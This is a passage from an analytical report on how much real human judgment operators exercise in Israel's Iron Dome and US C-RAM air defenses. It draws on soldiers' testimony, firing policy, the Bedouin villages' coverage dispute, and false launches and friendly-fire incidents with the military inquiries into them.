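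Only the American accounts mention checking for clear airspace. The Israeli officers never mention friendly aircraft when they talk about rockets, although Defense Update says their display marks protected airspace where crews must take extra care. Israel may rely on software and rules for pilots to keep aircraft and interceptors apart, while helicopters using an American base have to fly close to its guns. The officers may also have avoided the subject for security reasons. The aircraft check is the clearest example of a crew adding information to a rocket's track, but the testimony supports it better for US C-RAM than for Iron Dome.

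### What soldiers can and cannot tell reporters

None of these soldiers spoke freely. Shaked needed permission before he could tell his mother about the Arrow launch. The general in charge of Israel's air defenses listened to the interviews with Shaked, Kisilov and Shavit. O and N are identified only by their initials. Most of the American accounts come from the military's own writers, whose job is partly to make their units look good.

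Ynet also chose its three officers because each had made a famous interception. All three had approved a shot, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate how often crews refuse a proposed one. Refusals make less attractive newspaper stories, because there is no interception and, if the crew was right, no rocket lands. A mistaken launch, such as one in March 2018 that followed a decision of about five seconds, is better evidence of how crews check.

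The reported times may also be inaccurate. N said that her four hours on October 7 felt like 10 minutes, and someone with that much adrenaline can't reliably tell 5 seconds from 10. Kisilov's figure of 14 seconds may be more accurate, since he was debriefed that night and could have learned it from the system's records. O's three to five seconds and the Ohio National Guard's four to five are round numbers for a type of event, not measurements of a particular one.

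The sources have different biases, though. A military that wants to honor its soldiers will tend to exaggerate their part in the decision, while manufacturers and the trade press tend to emphasize what the machine can do. Defense Update was describing a demonstration of the battle management system and had reason to stress its automation, but its account still included a request for the operator's permission. Because sources with opposing biases agree on human approval, it is the best-supported part of the Iron Dome testimony. Only soldiers and their commanders support the claim that soldiers exercise complex judgment in those seconds.

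N called her responses automatic, and Kelly called himself a babysitter. These remarks are more credible because neither speaker gained anything by making them. Both suggest a narrower role than headlines about heroic split-second decisions imply.

Better evidence almost certainly exists. The commander in *Vigilant to threat from Iran* said that her battery debriefs both successes and failures, and that after a failed interception she asks whether the crew could have done something differently or whether the rocket was beyond the system's abilities. A battery commander in the 2025 article also said that every event gets a debriefing. Answering the question about a failed interception requires reconstructing what the computer proposed and when the crew responded. With enough of these reconstructions, the Israeli military could count how often crews approved the recommended plan, chose another,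 overrode the system or let a request expire, and why. The soldiers' accounts include none of these counts.

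## What people decide before an attack begins

Officers who approve a shot in seconds work under orders and settings that other people chose earlier. Those choices affect which rockets the computer proposes shooting at, which weapon it recommends and whether the officer has to ask anyone before firing. Israel publishes few details, but its officials' statements give a rough picture.

| Choice | Who makes it | How often it changes | Effect on what the crew sees |
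|---|---|---|---|
| Map of defended areas | Military and defense ministry; exact office not public | Not public | No proposed shot at a rocket bound for unmarked ground |
| Sensitivity of detection | Apparently the air defense command | Apparently between quiet periods and war | More or fewer tracks classed as rockets |
| Interceptors per threat | Air defense commander | Between quiet periods and war | One Tamir in the plan, or two |
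| Priorities when stock is short | Air force commander | As stocks and available batteries change | A different weapon, or no shot |
| No-fire zones | Not public | Presumably with aircraft routes | Plans that avoid certain airspace |
| Battery positions | Military | Over months, faster in a war | Only rockets within reach |
| Authority to fire | Senior commanders, through standing orders | Not public; differs by weapon and target | Freedom to fire, or a call to a superior |

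### Which ground to defend

Moshe Patel, the head of Israel's missile defense organization, said in CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* (2023) that Israel does not waste interceptors on rockets heading for the sea, the desert or other uninhabited areas. He said at least a quarter of the almost 1,500 rockets fired in the May 2023 fighting landed inside Gaza.

To apply this rule, someone has to decide what counts as a populated place. A city does, but a lone farmhouse is harder to classify. The answer may also depend on the size of the war. In 2017 Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, then the commander of Israel's air defenses, told Ynet that Israel would not be able to protect everything in a future war with Hezbollah. He said dense cities and important assets would have priority over more open, thinly populated areas. A village inside the defended area could therefore get no interceptor while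 a city was under attack. Haimovich was describing a plan, and his remarks don't show what Israel did in later wars.

American commanders made a similar but cruder choice when they put guns at only a few of the bases that had C-RAM warning equipment. The other bases could warn of an attack but had no C-RAM guns, so officers there had no shots to approve.

### Quiet periods and emergencies

In March 2018, after Iron Dome had launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, Haimovich said he would intercept threats in quiet times that he would not intercept in an emergency, according to Ynet's *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. He also said he would send two interceptors at a threat if necessary and was not afraid of running out.

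He did not explain how the policy reaches the crew. Technicians may raise the software's thresholds for how closely a track must resemble a rocket's or how likely the rocket must be to land in a defended area. The crew would then see fewer proposals in a war. Commanders could instead leave the software alone and order crews to be more selective, so crews would see the same proposals and refuse more of them. Anyone who used refusal rates to judge how carefully crews think would need to know which method Israel uses.

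A sensitive setting also makes each proposal less trustworthy in quiet times. If it produces one false alarm a month, half of the proposals are false in a month with one real rocket, compared with about 1 in 500 in a month of war with 500 real threats. Crews therefore have the most reason to doubt the computer when their commanders most want them to fire. The policy still makes sense while few rockets are coming and Tamirs are plentiful.

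The number of interceptors to fire per rocket involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a battery has 60 Tamirs, each with an independent 80 percent chance of a hit. Against 20 rockets, firing one Tamir at each lets 4 through on average, while firing two lets through fewer than 1. Against 60 rockets, firing one at each lets 12 through, while firing two uses up all 60 interceptors on the first 30 rockets and lets about 31 through. Firing two therefore works better in a small attack and much worse in a large one, but a crew looking at a single rocket cannot tell which it will be facing ten minutes later.

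### Rationing interceptors

The best account of how interceptor stocks affect firing policy dates from March 2026 and concerns larger weapons than Iron Dome. Israel used David's Sling, its medium-range system, against Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at the southern cities of Dimona and Arad, and failed to stop them. The alternative was Arrow 3, which intercepts missiles above the atmosphere. Ynet reported that the air defense force chooses which system to fire under a policy set by the air force commander, who considers interceptor stocks and available batteries. A David's Sling interceptor costs about $320,000 and an Arrow 3 about $650,000, but officials said the choice of David's Sling had more to do with reserves than money.

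Some security officials criticized this use of David's Sling because intercepting missiles at low altitude scatters debris and bomblets over populated areas. The air force replied that the system had stopped the same type of missile before. They were arguing about a policy on interceptor stocks rather than an officer's judgment that night. The report does not show that the air force rations Tamirs in the same way.

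According to Patel, Israel's rule is to use the cheapest interceptor that can do the job, so Iron Dome comes first where it is good enough and David's Sling comes next. The systems' computers coordinate this automatically, but an operator who doubts that Iron Dome will be enough can also fire a David's Sling interceptor.

These rules divide up a stock of missiles whose size depends on orders placed years earlier. One security official said that Israel today fires the missiles it ordered two or three years ago. Software can change much faster. According to Patel, engineers update Iron Dome with lessons from combat within days or hours, sometimes while the fighting continues.

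### Positions, no-fire zones and permission to fire

If one battery defends up to 150 square kilometers, ten cover at most 1,500, or about 7 percent of Israel, so the military has to choose which places get one. Lieutenant Kisilov's battery had been in Eilat for only seven months when he shot at the four rockets from Sinai, and he would have had no decision to make if commanders had sent it elsewhere. Patel said David's Sling can cover gaps between Iron Dome batteries, which makes their positions less critical but requires a more expensive interceptor.

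Less public information is available about no-fire zones. A zone that is too large can keep the computer from planning a good shot, and a missing zone can put an aircraft at risk. A crew might notice an outdated zone on the display, but only if someone had told them that the air traffic had changed.

Senior commanders also decide in advance who may fire without asking. Kisilov and Shaked fired without consulting a superior, while Shavit first asked the air force commander, but all three said they acted under existing orders. Commanders who delegate this way give up the decision about a particular rocket but keep control over which kinds of target an officer may engage and under what conditions.

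### The same rocket under two settings

A hypothetical example shows how much these settings matter. A rocket's predicted impact point is in the middle of a small village, and the prediction error has a standard deviation of 200 meters along the line of flight. The village extends 150 meters in each direction along that line, and a town begins 250 meters beyond the predicted impact point. If both places are wide enough that sideways errors don't matter, the rocket has about a 55 percent chance of landing in the village and an 11 percent chance of reaching the town.

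Suppose a town is always on the map of defended areas. In quiet times, the military requires at least a 10 percent chance that an incoming rocket will hit defended ground before the computer proposes a shot. In a war, it requires 30 percent. These figures are only an example, as Israel has not published its real thresholds.

| | Quiet times: 10% threshold | War: 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Village on the map | 65% chance: shot proposed | 65% chance: shot proposed |
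| Village not on the map | 11% chance: shot proposed | 11% chance: rocket ignored |

The radar data and the crew are the same in all four cases. If the village is on the map and the quiet-time threshold is in use, the crew approves a shot and the rocket probably never lands. If the village is missing from the map and the wartime threshold is in use, the crew gets no proposal to approve, and the rocket will more likely than not hit the village.

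In quiet times, even the unmarked village gets some protection because it is close to the town. Its residents could watch Iron Dome intercept rockets overhead for years, reasonably conclude that it was defending them, and learn only in a war that they were wrong.

### The Bedouin villages of the Negev

Israelis have argued over a real case of this kind for more than a decade. In the Negev, Israel's southern desert, about 90,000 Bedouin citizens live in dozens of villages that the state does not recognize, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *3 years after Bedouin hero rescued 30 people on Oct. 7* (2026). Many of the villages are older than the state. New Lines Magazine's *Unrecognized and Unprotected Bedouin Villages in Israel's War Zone* explains that others formed when Bedouin rejected the towns Israel had built for them and returned to land their families had used before.

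Residents cannot get building permits, so they cannot legally build concrete shelters, and many live in shacks or houses of corrugated metal. Residents and several rights groups have long claimed that Iron Dome's map classifies their villages as "open areas". If so, the computer treats a rocket heading for their homes like one heading for empty desert.

The claim reached Israel's Supreme Court during the 2014 war. On July 14 a rocket severely injured two young sisters in one of the villages. Two days later the Association for Civil Rights in Israel and other groups petitioned the court on behalf of residents. The groups asked mainly for portable shelters and clear rules on building protected spaces. They also cited media reports that Iron Dome did not intercept rockets fired toward the villages.

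The court heard the case the next day. *State* (2014), from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, gives the petitioners' account of the opposing side. It reports that officials said protecting the villages was a low priority because relatively few rockets fell there. They advised residents to lie on the ground and refused to say whether the villages were within Iron Dome's range. On July 19 a rocket killed Auda al-Wadj, a 32-year-old villager, and wounded four of his relatives.

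On July 20, the court's three judges declined to interfere with operational decisions in the middle of a war, according to the Negev Coexistence Forum's *Supreme Court Denied Urgent Petition for Immediate Protection for Bedouin Villages* (2014). The Jerusalem Post's *High Court rejects petition demanding bomb shelters in southern Beduin villages* reported that the judges found no discrimination and accepted that limited resources and a lower threat explained the lack of immediate protection. They also affirmed that the state must protect everyone in danger, whether or not it recognizes the place where they live, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's Hebrew review of shelters in Arab towns (2024).

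The defense ministry gave the judges no data on how Iron Dome operates, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel's *High Court of Justice Refuses to Intervene in Lack of Protection* (2014). The judges still wrote that they believed its use was based on practical considerations, regardless of whether a settlement appeared on a map. They were trusting the military and made no finding about what the map contained.

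The judges left the long-term question open, and the two sides argued about it for years. The state cited the lower risk, gaps in protection elsewhere and its budget, and said it could place Iron Dome batteries as it saw fit. In April 2015 the petitioners replied that counting rockets understates the danger, because each one is more likely to kill people who have flimsy walls and no shelter. They were still contesting the state's answers in March 2017 (Association for Civil Rights in Israel, *תגובת העותרים להודעה המעדכנת מטעם המשיבים 1-2*, 2017). The court never ordered the state to provide the shelters, according to the Negev Coexistence Forum's *Lack of protection against missiles and rockets in the unrecognized villages* (2023).

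The map came up again in May 2021, when rockets fell on several villages. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (2021) and other groups wrote to Defense Minister Benny Gantz, demanding that the military define the villages as "populated areas" in Iron Dome. Saeed al-Harumi, a member of parliament, formally asked Gantz whether the system classed them as open ground. Gantz replied that Iron Dome covers every "continuous cluster of buildings", including those in unrecognized villages.

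This is the most specific official answer on record, and it describes a rule based on buildings, not legal status. But even a neutral rule could leave out many villagers, because their houses may be far apart. The state's own Hebrew term for these communities means "dispersion". Gantz didn't say how close buildings must be to count as a cluster. If the houses in a village stand 100 meters apart, the whole village is one cluster under a 150-meter limit, but it has no cluster under a 50-meter limit.

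The two sides have not agreed since. By November 2023, according to the Negev Coexistence Forum, official spokesmen maintained that the protected area included the villages' whole region. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel's *Lack of Protection in Unrecognized Villages* reports that a new petition in August 2024 claimed the villages had no Iron Dome coverage. In March 2026 the Joint Negev Emergency Room (2026), an advocacy body, repeated in a Hebrew policy paper that the map marked the villages as open areas and asked for a change. Its evidence was a 2025 review by the Israel Democracy Institute, whose 2024 review had presented the point only as a claim people had raised over the years, so the repetition adds little independent support.

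The deaths don't settle the question either. The Regional Council for Unrecognized Villages (2023) said in December that Bedouin villages with about 1.5 percent of Israel's population had suffered 33 percent of the deaths from rockets, 22 times their share. Missing shelters, thin walls and a lack of sirens could produce that gap even if Iron Dome defended everyone equally. The Negev Coexistence Forum names seven Bedouin killed by rockets in the first weeks of the war. Three lived in places it lists as recognized, and the other four were boys from one family in an unrecognized village.

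The sirens provide better evidence that legal status can affect protection. The Home Front Command, the military body responsible for civil defense, told Israel's state comptroller that it was difficult to invest public money in a settlement without legal standing. This suggests the judges may have been too trusting, but it is only indirect evidence about Iron Dome because the air force operates the batteries.

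Given Gantz's answer and the later assurances, the map probably no longer leaves out every village, but it may still have gaps around scattered homes. The military could largely resolve this by showing a court the map, or a list of the rockets predicted to land in the villages and how Iron Dome responded to each. Residents still have few other defenses. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, reported in March that a missile fragment had seriously wounded a doctor in al-Sara, a village with three shelters for about 500 people. Residents said that when some of them built their own shelters, the authorities issued demolition orders.

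### What an operator can still change

Ministers, commanders and judges shaped the villages' protection, and console operators had no part in it. An operator could, in principle, correct the result for a single rocket. Patel, the official responsible for developing Iron Dome, said that the system recommends whether to shoot and the operator can overrule it either way. The operator can order an interception that the computer gives only a 50 percent chance, or refuse one that it rates as certain to hit. Patel said the designers originally thought a person would have no time to intervene. The trade press is less clear than he is about the power to refuse.

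The power to force a shot would help an unmarked village only if the officer already knew people lived there. An officer who grew up nearby might use it when few rockets were coming in, but in a barrage the crew would be busy with the rockets the computer had marked as dangerous.

Policy statements like Patel's and Haimovich's can show who holds discretion and roughly what limits it, but not how crews use it. For example, an officer allowed to refuse any shot might never feel free to do so if the commander has said that he takes no chances with civilians. Patel gave no figures for how often operators overrule the computer in either direction.

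## What false launches, friendly fire and missed rockets show

According to Patel, operators can overrule the computer. The best test of whether they do is a case where the computer was wrong. Some of these cases have become public, usually because residents filmed an interceptor, a rocket landed, or a journalist learned that Israel had fired at its own aircraft. The military investigated most of them itself and published only a few sentences about each.

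### Machine-gun fire near Zikim

On March 25, 2018, Hamas held a live-fire exercise in Gaza. Late that night, Iron Dome's radar picked up heavy machine-gun fire, and the computer tracked it as rockets heading for Zikim, an Israeli community just north of the Gaza Strip, although nobody had launched any. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports that the crew fired 10 interceptors, while *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) puts the number at about 20. At $50,000 each, the interceptors cost $500,000 or about $1 million.

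Bullets are ballistic too, so checking for free fall could not have exposed the mistake, but measuring drag might have. A half-inch bullet weighing 45 grams has more than twice the frontal area per kilogram of the 81 mm mortar round in the earlier simulations, so air slows it faster. However, the computer needs time to measure drag, and a crew could use the result only if the display showed it.

An officer who knew that Hamas was holding an exercise with live ammunition that day would have had reason to doubt a sudden group of short-range tracks. The published accounts do not say whether anyone had warned the battery about the exercise. Commanders had raised the system's sensitivity because of demonstrations planned along the border, which made the computer more likely than usual to mistake gunfire for rockets.

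Haimovich, the air defense commander, said the crew had five seconds to decide because the range was only 5 kilometers. That is close to the 4 seconds calculated earlier for a flat shot from that distance. The short deadline explains the first launch better than the last. Ynet described a series of sirens over several minutes, with interceptors launched one after another. Each new burst of gunfire may have produced new tracks with their own five-second deadlines, but by the tenth interceptor the crew had probably had time to notice that the earlier ones were hitting nothing.

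Haimovich blamed "over-sensitivity" and denied any human or technical error. According to Ahronheim, he said that the battery commander had acted professionally and made the proper decision.

### If approving a false track was correct

This verdict means an officer can act correctly by approving a shot at a rocket that does not exist, which makes it hard to see what the approval is for.

Haimovich answered that he takes no chances with civilians, and a simple calculation partly supports him. Suppose a rocket that lands in a town does $1 million of harm on average, counting deaths, injuries and damage, and a $50,000 Tamir interceptor stops it nine times in ten. Firing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real rocket exceeds about 5.6 percent (50,000 divided by 900,000). An officer who thought the track was 90 percent likely to be gunfire should still have fired, even though the interceptor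 would probably be wasted.

The same arithmetic shows that unequal costs lower the standard of proof but don't remove it. At a 2 percent chance of a real rocket, the expected benefit of firing is $18,000, too little to justify a launch. A false launch also does harm beyond the price of the missile. Gross notes that false alarms can teach residents to ignore sirens. That night, an Israeli tank also fired on two Hamas positions in response to the gunfire. Gross suggests the army may have mistakenly believed that Hamas had aimed the exercise at Israel. Because of these harms, a real rocket must be more likely before firing makes sense, and somebody has to estimate how likely it is.

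Haimovich's own description leaves little room for the crew to do so. According to Ynet, he told reporters it had made no difference to him whether a mortar, rocket or machine gun had produced the track. Ahronheim quotes him as saying that anything launched from the ground toward Israel counts as a threat. Under that rule, the officer doesn't have to decide what the object is. He confirms that the track is heading toward Israel, which the computer has already calculated, and perhaps that no aircraft is in the way.

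The approval at Zikim seems to have worked much like a fire brigade's response to an alarm. A standing rule sends the firefighters out, so they act correctly even when the alarm is false, but they don't decide whether it is convincing enough to answer. The approval could have stopped a shot that endangered an aircraft, but it offered almost no protection against a false ballistic track in a quiet week. It failed the information test for a substantive approval and probably the alternatives test too, since the commander had already decided which risk he preferred.

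The denial of human error is also too broad, because people chose the sensitivity setting. They may have chosen well, since a setting that never produces a false alarm would probably miss real rockets. Haimovich told reporters that the air force constantly tries to balance these two risks. But in that case the false launch was a foreseeable result of the commanders' choice, and the officer at the console had little to do with it.

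### Two other launches at nothing

Gunfire had already caused a false launch more than two years earlier, in November 2015, when shooting inside Gaza set off sirens and the Iron Dome battery at Ashkelon fired one interceptor, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). A recent upgrade had made the system highly sensitive. The missile exploded in midair once it became clear that it had no target, but it is unclear from the report whether a soldier ordered this or it happened automatically.

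The military therefore knew by 2018 that gunfire could produce a convincing false track. It could have trained crews on recordings of the earlier incident, or told them when Hamas planned to shoot. If it did either, that did not prevent the launch at Zikim.

On February 4, 2023, a crew fired two interceptors near Sderot, a town beside Gaza. The military announced that it had shot down a drone, then withdrew the claim. *IDF defends use of Iron Dome after walking back claim* (Fabian, 2023) reports that the inquiry could not establish that there had been a drone or any other target. It still concluded that the soldiers had followed protocol and acted "with correct operational judgment."

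An inquiry can reach both conclusions only if it judges the crew by what appeared on the screen. That standard is fair to the soldiers, who had nothing else to go on. But under it, a verdict of "correct judgment" gives very little information about whether the crew detected, or could have detected, a machine error.

### The drone operator who did not answer

During the fighting of May 2021, Iron Dome shot down a Skylark, a small Israeli reconnaissance drone. The radar had shown an aircraft approaching Israel from Gaza, but its path didn't show whose it was. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021) considers it very unlikely that such a small drone carries the equipment that answers a friendly radar's coded signal. The hand-launched version weighs only 7 kilograms. Crews were also new to shooting down drones in combat, because Iron Dome downed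 its first hostile one during the same conflict.

The air force ran the battery, but the crew's best source of information was the drone's operator, who belonged to an artillery unit. According to The Jewish Press (2021), relaying a report by the Israeli broadcaster Kan 11, the operator had not coordinated the flight and did not answer an inquiry. A source told Kan 11 that the shootdown then became inevitable. The reports don't include how long the crew waited for an answer.

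The preliminary inquiry blamed human error but also found that the battery had followed protocol. Both findings can be true if the error was the failure to coordinate. The crew, or someone acting for it, had tried to learn something the radar could not show, and nobody is known to have done that at Zikim. But the attempt depended on a person elsewhere answering in time, and the crew treated silence as a sign of hostility. More time would not have helped an officer much if the operator was never going to respond.

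The episode also embarrassed Israel because its officials had argued that Iron Dome could tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones. The War Zone, citing the newspaper Haaretz, reported that a foreign aviation authority had let civilian flights continue during the fighting after hearing that argument. A passenger jet is far easier to identify than a Skylark, so the shootdown doesn't show that airliners were in similar danger.

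### Stopping a missile after launch

In the same conflict, a Tamir flew toward an Israeli F-15 fighter jet. According to Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*, the crew on the ground noticed the error and ordered the missile to destroy itself seconds before impact. The F-15's crew didn't know about it until they landed and found shrapnel damage on the fuselage.

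Accounts differ on when the mistake began. Israel Hayom says the missile wrongly identified the jet as a target. Israel National News, citing Channel 12, reports that the crew fired at a real rocket and the interceptor then changed direction and locked onto the jet, which had entered the interception area. The Jerusalem Post also describes a missile launched at a Hamas rocket. If the crew did fire at a rocket, the officer may have been right to approve the launch at the time. In that case, checking the rocket's track more carefully would not have prevented the danger, but a warning that an F-15 was about to cross the area might have.

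This is the clearest public case of operators catching a dangerous error that the automation missed. The military's statement confirmed a "complex, aerial incident" but did not mention the order to self-destruct, so that detail comes only from news reports. The shrapnel damage shows how late the missile exploded. If the operators had spent a few more seconds approving another rocket, Israel might have lost the jet and its crew.

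It also shows that a person may still be able to intervene after launch. If an interceptor flies for 6 seconds, the crew has 6 more seconds to notice that something is wrong. Stopping the missile requires less certainty than launching it, because a mistaken stop would probably waste one Tamir and perhaps let one rocket through. In a barrage, though, the crew must also judge the next targets in those seconds. Nobody has published how often crews manage to watch a missile they have already fired.

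A similar fault killed a sailor in August 2024. During a large attack by Hezbollah, a crew fired a Tamir at a drone off northern Israel, and the missile exploded at or just above an Israeli patrol boat. *Israeli Navy sailor killed, two hurt by interceptor missile amid Hezbollah attack* (Fabian, 2024) reports that the military suspected the interceptor had switched from the drone to the boat. The military thought it less likely that the missile had hit a drone directly overhead and fragments had fallen on the boat's crew. Israel National News reports that an inquiry by the navy and the air force concluded that a rare malfunction had changed the missile's target in flight.

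The drone was real and hostile, so the decision to fire appears sound. Neither report mentions an attempt to destroy the missile. The soldiers at the battery may not have had the boat on their display, or may not have had time to act. The air force said it had never encountered such a switch before, which is hard to reconcile with the Channel 12 account of the F-15.

### Israeli drones over the north

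Friendly drones remained a problem after 2021. In May 2022, soldiers near the Lebanese border fired two interceptors at what they believed was a Hezbollah drone that had crossed into Israel. The drone was Israeli, and both missiles missed. "Due to a misidentification, the air defense soldiers launched interceptors," the military said, according to Ynetnews' *Iron Dome triggered on Lebanon border after misidentification* (2022). Officials attributed this launch to the soldiers' mistake, whereas in 2018 they had blamed a setting.

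About eight months into the war that began in October 2023, artillery soldiers launched a Skylark drone near the border town of Shlomi to scout the area. The air defense system misidentified it as a Hezbollah drone, and a Tamir interceptor destroyed it. Senior officers told Calcalist for *Iron Dome's new nemesis* that such mistakes had already brought down several of the unit's drones. Crews had also killed migrating cranes, whose height, speed and weak radar echo resemble a drone's. One officer said that when there is doubt, "we launch Iron Dome interceptors."

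That applies the Zikim rule to drones, where the reasoning for it is weaker. A slow drone often gives a crew time to call someone, as Lieutenant O did near Haifa, and holding fire for 20 seconds may do little harm. With a drone, a phone call is also more likely to resolve the doubt. The rule makes most sense when the drone appears very late or nobody the crew can call knows what is flying.

In May 2024, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Pruden, a US Marine Corps officer, estimated at a military exhibition that 40 percent of the drones Israel had knocked out were its own, according to *Israel Is Shooting Down A Lot Of Its Own Drones* (Trevithick, 2024). He did not give a period, a place or the number of drones. His example was of soldiers on the front line in Gaza who see a small drone they can't immediately identify, so the figure may have little to do with Iron Dome.

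Pruden's number, if accurate, means that about 40 percent of the drones shot down were Israeli, not that crews are wrong about 40 percent of the drones they see. Suppose 1,000 drones fly over an area, 980 of them Israeli and 20 hostile. Defenders shoot down 18 of the hostile drones and 12 of their own. Friendly fire is then 12 of 30 shootdowns, or 40 percent, although the defenders correctly spared almost 99 percent of the Israeli drones. An army that flies many drones against an enemy that flies few will have a high share of friendly fire even if its soldiers are careful. The share could also be high because the soldiers shoot at everything. Telling these explanations apart requires a count of the drones they let pass.

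### Faults that no approval could fix

A rocket can get through because equipment fails, because the geometry leaves too little time to intercept it, or because of a decision by the crew or someone else.

On May 11, 2021, an Iron Dome battery at Ashkelon malfunctioned around noon. Julian (2021) reported the fault and its repair the same day. Fabian (2023), in *IDF*, wrote that the fault stopped the battery from intercepting some rockets during a massive barrage and may have been responsible for the deaths of two women. The barrage itself could also explain the missed rockets, wholly or in part. Hamas claimed to have fired 137 rockets at Ashkelon and nearby Ashdod in five minutes, according to Daily Sabah, or one every 2.2 seconds. When a battery fails in such a barrage, neighboring batteries also have more rockets to intercept. The military has not published what the crew saw on its screens,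 so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault removed the proposed shots or prevented approved ones from launching.

The causes of two failures in May 2023 are clearer. Early in the month, a technical failure reduced Iron Dome's success rate to about 60 percent during a volley of around 26 rockets, compared with roughly 90 percent for that round of fighting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome tech failure let in Gaza rockets* (2023). One rocket hit a construction site in Sderot and wounded three people. On May 11, a crew launched an interceptor at a rocket headed for Rehovot, 45 kilometers from Gaza, but the interceptor missed because of what the military called a technical fault. The rocket killed one person. The system had selected the right target and the crew had fired, so better judgment by the crew would not have prevented the miss.

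Some official explanations are too vague to show whether people or equipment caused a failure. When rockets from Gaza went unopposed on several occasions while Amikam Norkin commanded the air force, an inquiry cited "technical and operational components" but ruled out human error and a detection malfunction, according to Israel National News. An operational component might be a setting, a battery's position or an order about which rockets to ignore, all of which people choose, even if no soldier made a mistake that day.

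The largest failure is also the hardest to break down by cause. JNS's *IDF report highlights failure of air-defense system on Oct. 7* reports that a military investigation found that air defenses failed to intercept half of the rockets Hamas fired on October 7, 2023, and puts the number fired in the first four hours at 3,700. If "half" means half of everything fired, the defense made about 1,850 interceptions, more than twice the number of interceptors ten fully loaded batteries hold. It may instead mean half of the rockets that threatened defended areas. Neither this figure nor the other accounts of that morning separate late approvals from other causes.

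### A road and a soccer field in the Golan

In July 2024, a rocket from Lebanon killed Noa and Nir Baranes in their car in the Golan Heights. The preliminary inquiry found that Iron Dome had not tried to intercept it, because the air force classifies roads as "open areas," according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF investigation*. That classification was the decisive human choice, made long before the attack and probably far from the console. The crew could have saved the couple only by overriding the computer and firing at the rocket, during a barrage of about 40 rockets and with no obvious way of knowing that a car was there.

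Later that month, on July 27, a rocket hit a soccer field in Majdal Shams, a Druze town in the Golan, and killed 12 children. A military official told the Associated Press (AP) that Iron Dome's radar had detected the launch but that no interceptor was fired (*How did the strike on a Golan Heights soccer field happen?*). Hezbollah denied responsibility and claimed that a Tamir interceptor had hit the field (Institute for the Study of War, 2024). A weapons researcher at Human Rights Watch told AP that the damage did not look like that of a malfunctioning interceptor, and the crater and a flattened fence pointed to a rocket from the north.

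The military first suggested that the flight had been too short for an interception. The rocket came from about 10 kilometers away, which by the earlier formula means about 45 seconds of flight for a 45-degree launch and 27 for a 20-degree one. The initial investigation found that sirens sounded 20 seconds before impact, according to JNS's *IDF on deadly Golan attack* (2024), so by then the computer had at least a rough impact point. If an interceptor needed 6 to 10 seconds to reach the rocket and had to reach it 5 seconds before impact, a crew would have had 5 to 9 seconds to decide, compared with the 5 seconds Haimovich's crew had.

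Distance alone is therefore a weak explanation. The terrain and the rocket's low path, which the investigation also blamed, are more convincing. A ridge can hide a low rocket from the radar for part of its flight, and the resulting track may be good enough to sound a siren but too poor to launch an interceptor. In Globes' *How rocket fired at Majdal Shams got through*, Israeli defense researcher Yehoshua Kalisky also suggested that a large number of targets or decoy drones might have overwhelmed the system.

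It is unclear from these accounts whether the computer proposed a shot. If it did not, the crew had nothing to approve. If it did and the proposal expired while an officer hesitated, the case would be a failure of human judgment. The evidence suggests that geometry was the cause, but the military could settle the question by releasing the relevant entry from the battery's log.

Other people's choices also affected the outcome. The Jerusalem Post (2024) asked why the Home Front Command had not restricted gatherings in the town, and reported that most casualties occurred as people ran to a shelter near the field. A limit on gatherings could have saved lives regardless of how Iron Dome performed.

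### Drones that nobody classified

The military has more readily admitted human error when a drone got through. In July 2024, a drone launched from Yemen killed a civilian in Tel Aviv. Sensors had detected it during part of its flight, but it reached the city "due to human error," according to Ynetnews' *'Bad incident': IDF says drone detected but not shot down*. Air force personnel had failed to classify the drone correctly, according to Lappin and Binnie's *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*. A later drone hit the terminal at Ramon Airport in southern Israel. The military's systems had detected it, but nobody had classed it as hostile, according to Ynetnews' *IDF*. The initial inquiry found no sign of a technical malfunction.

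In October 2024, a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at a base. Investigators later found a minute and a half of radar data showing what could have been a drone or a flock of birds, Ynetnews reported. The air force had not classified the object, partly because hundreds of other low-flying objects were on the radar. The crews that shot cranes had the same kind of evidence and made the opposite mistake. "When there is doubt, we launch" cannot be a general rule, because firing one Tamir at each of 300 doubtful objects would empty four or five batteries.

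These cases concern Israel's air defenses as a whole, and a different headquarters may have been watching the drones. They still show how a defense can fail when it depends on a person to classify the target. If no one identifies a drone, there may be no alarm and no proposed shot, whereas a computer sorts the rockets, so an officer's inattention may do no harm.

### What the inquiries count as an error

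The official explanations can be set against a different question: whether a better decision at the console could have prevented the outcome.

| Incident | Official explanation | Could the crew have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire at Zikim, 2018 | Over-sensitivity; no human or technical error | Yes, if it had reason to suspect gunfire |
| Skylark, May 2021 | Human error, within protocol | Yes, with an answer from the drone's operator |
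| Interceptor near F-15, May 2021 | Complex incident, under investigation | Perhaps before launch; it reportedly prevented a hit afterward |
| Rehovot, 2023 | Technical fault in the interceptor | No |
| Couple on Golan road, 2024 | Road classed as open area | Only by forcing a shot |
| Majdal Shams, 2024 | Terrain and low trajectory | Probably not |
| Patrol boat, 2024 | Rare malfunction in flight | Only by destroying the missile in time |

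In its published findings, the military blames human error in drone cases but almost never in rocket cases. This is partly because people have more to identify when the target is a drone. The military may also have an interest in avoiding blame, since a commander who publicly faulted an officer for firing at nothing would make other officers hesitate, and Haimovich wanted them to fire. After Iranian ballistic missiles hit Arad and Dimona in 2026, the air force again said that human error was not the cause, according to Israel National News. Such denials are weak evidence about what happened at the console, while an admission of error is stronger because the military gains little by making one.

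Early findings can also be wrong about basic facts. In August 2024, an interceptor hit a highway near the northern city of Nahariya and fatally injured a man. The military first said the interceptor was a malfunctioning Iron Dome missile (Fabian, *IDF says impact on northern highway caused by Iron Dome interceptor*, 2024). Nearly six months later, it confirmed that the missile had come from a different system (The Times of Israel, *IDF confirms interceptor that killed man in August was from auxiliary defense*, 2025). Most of the verdicts in the table are also preliminary.

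### The American record

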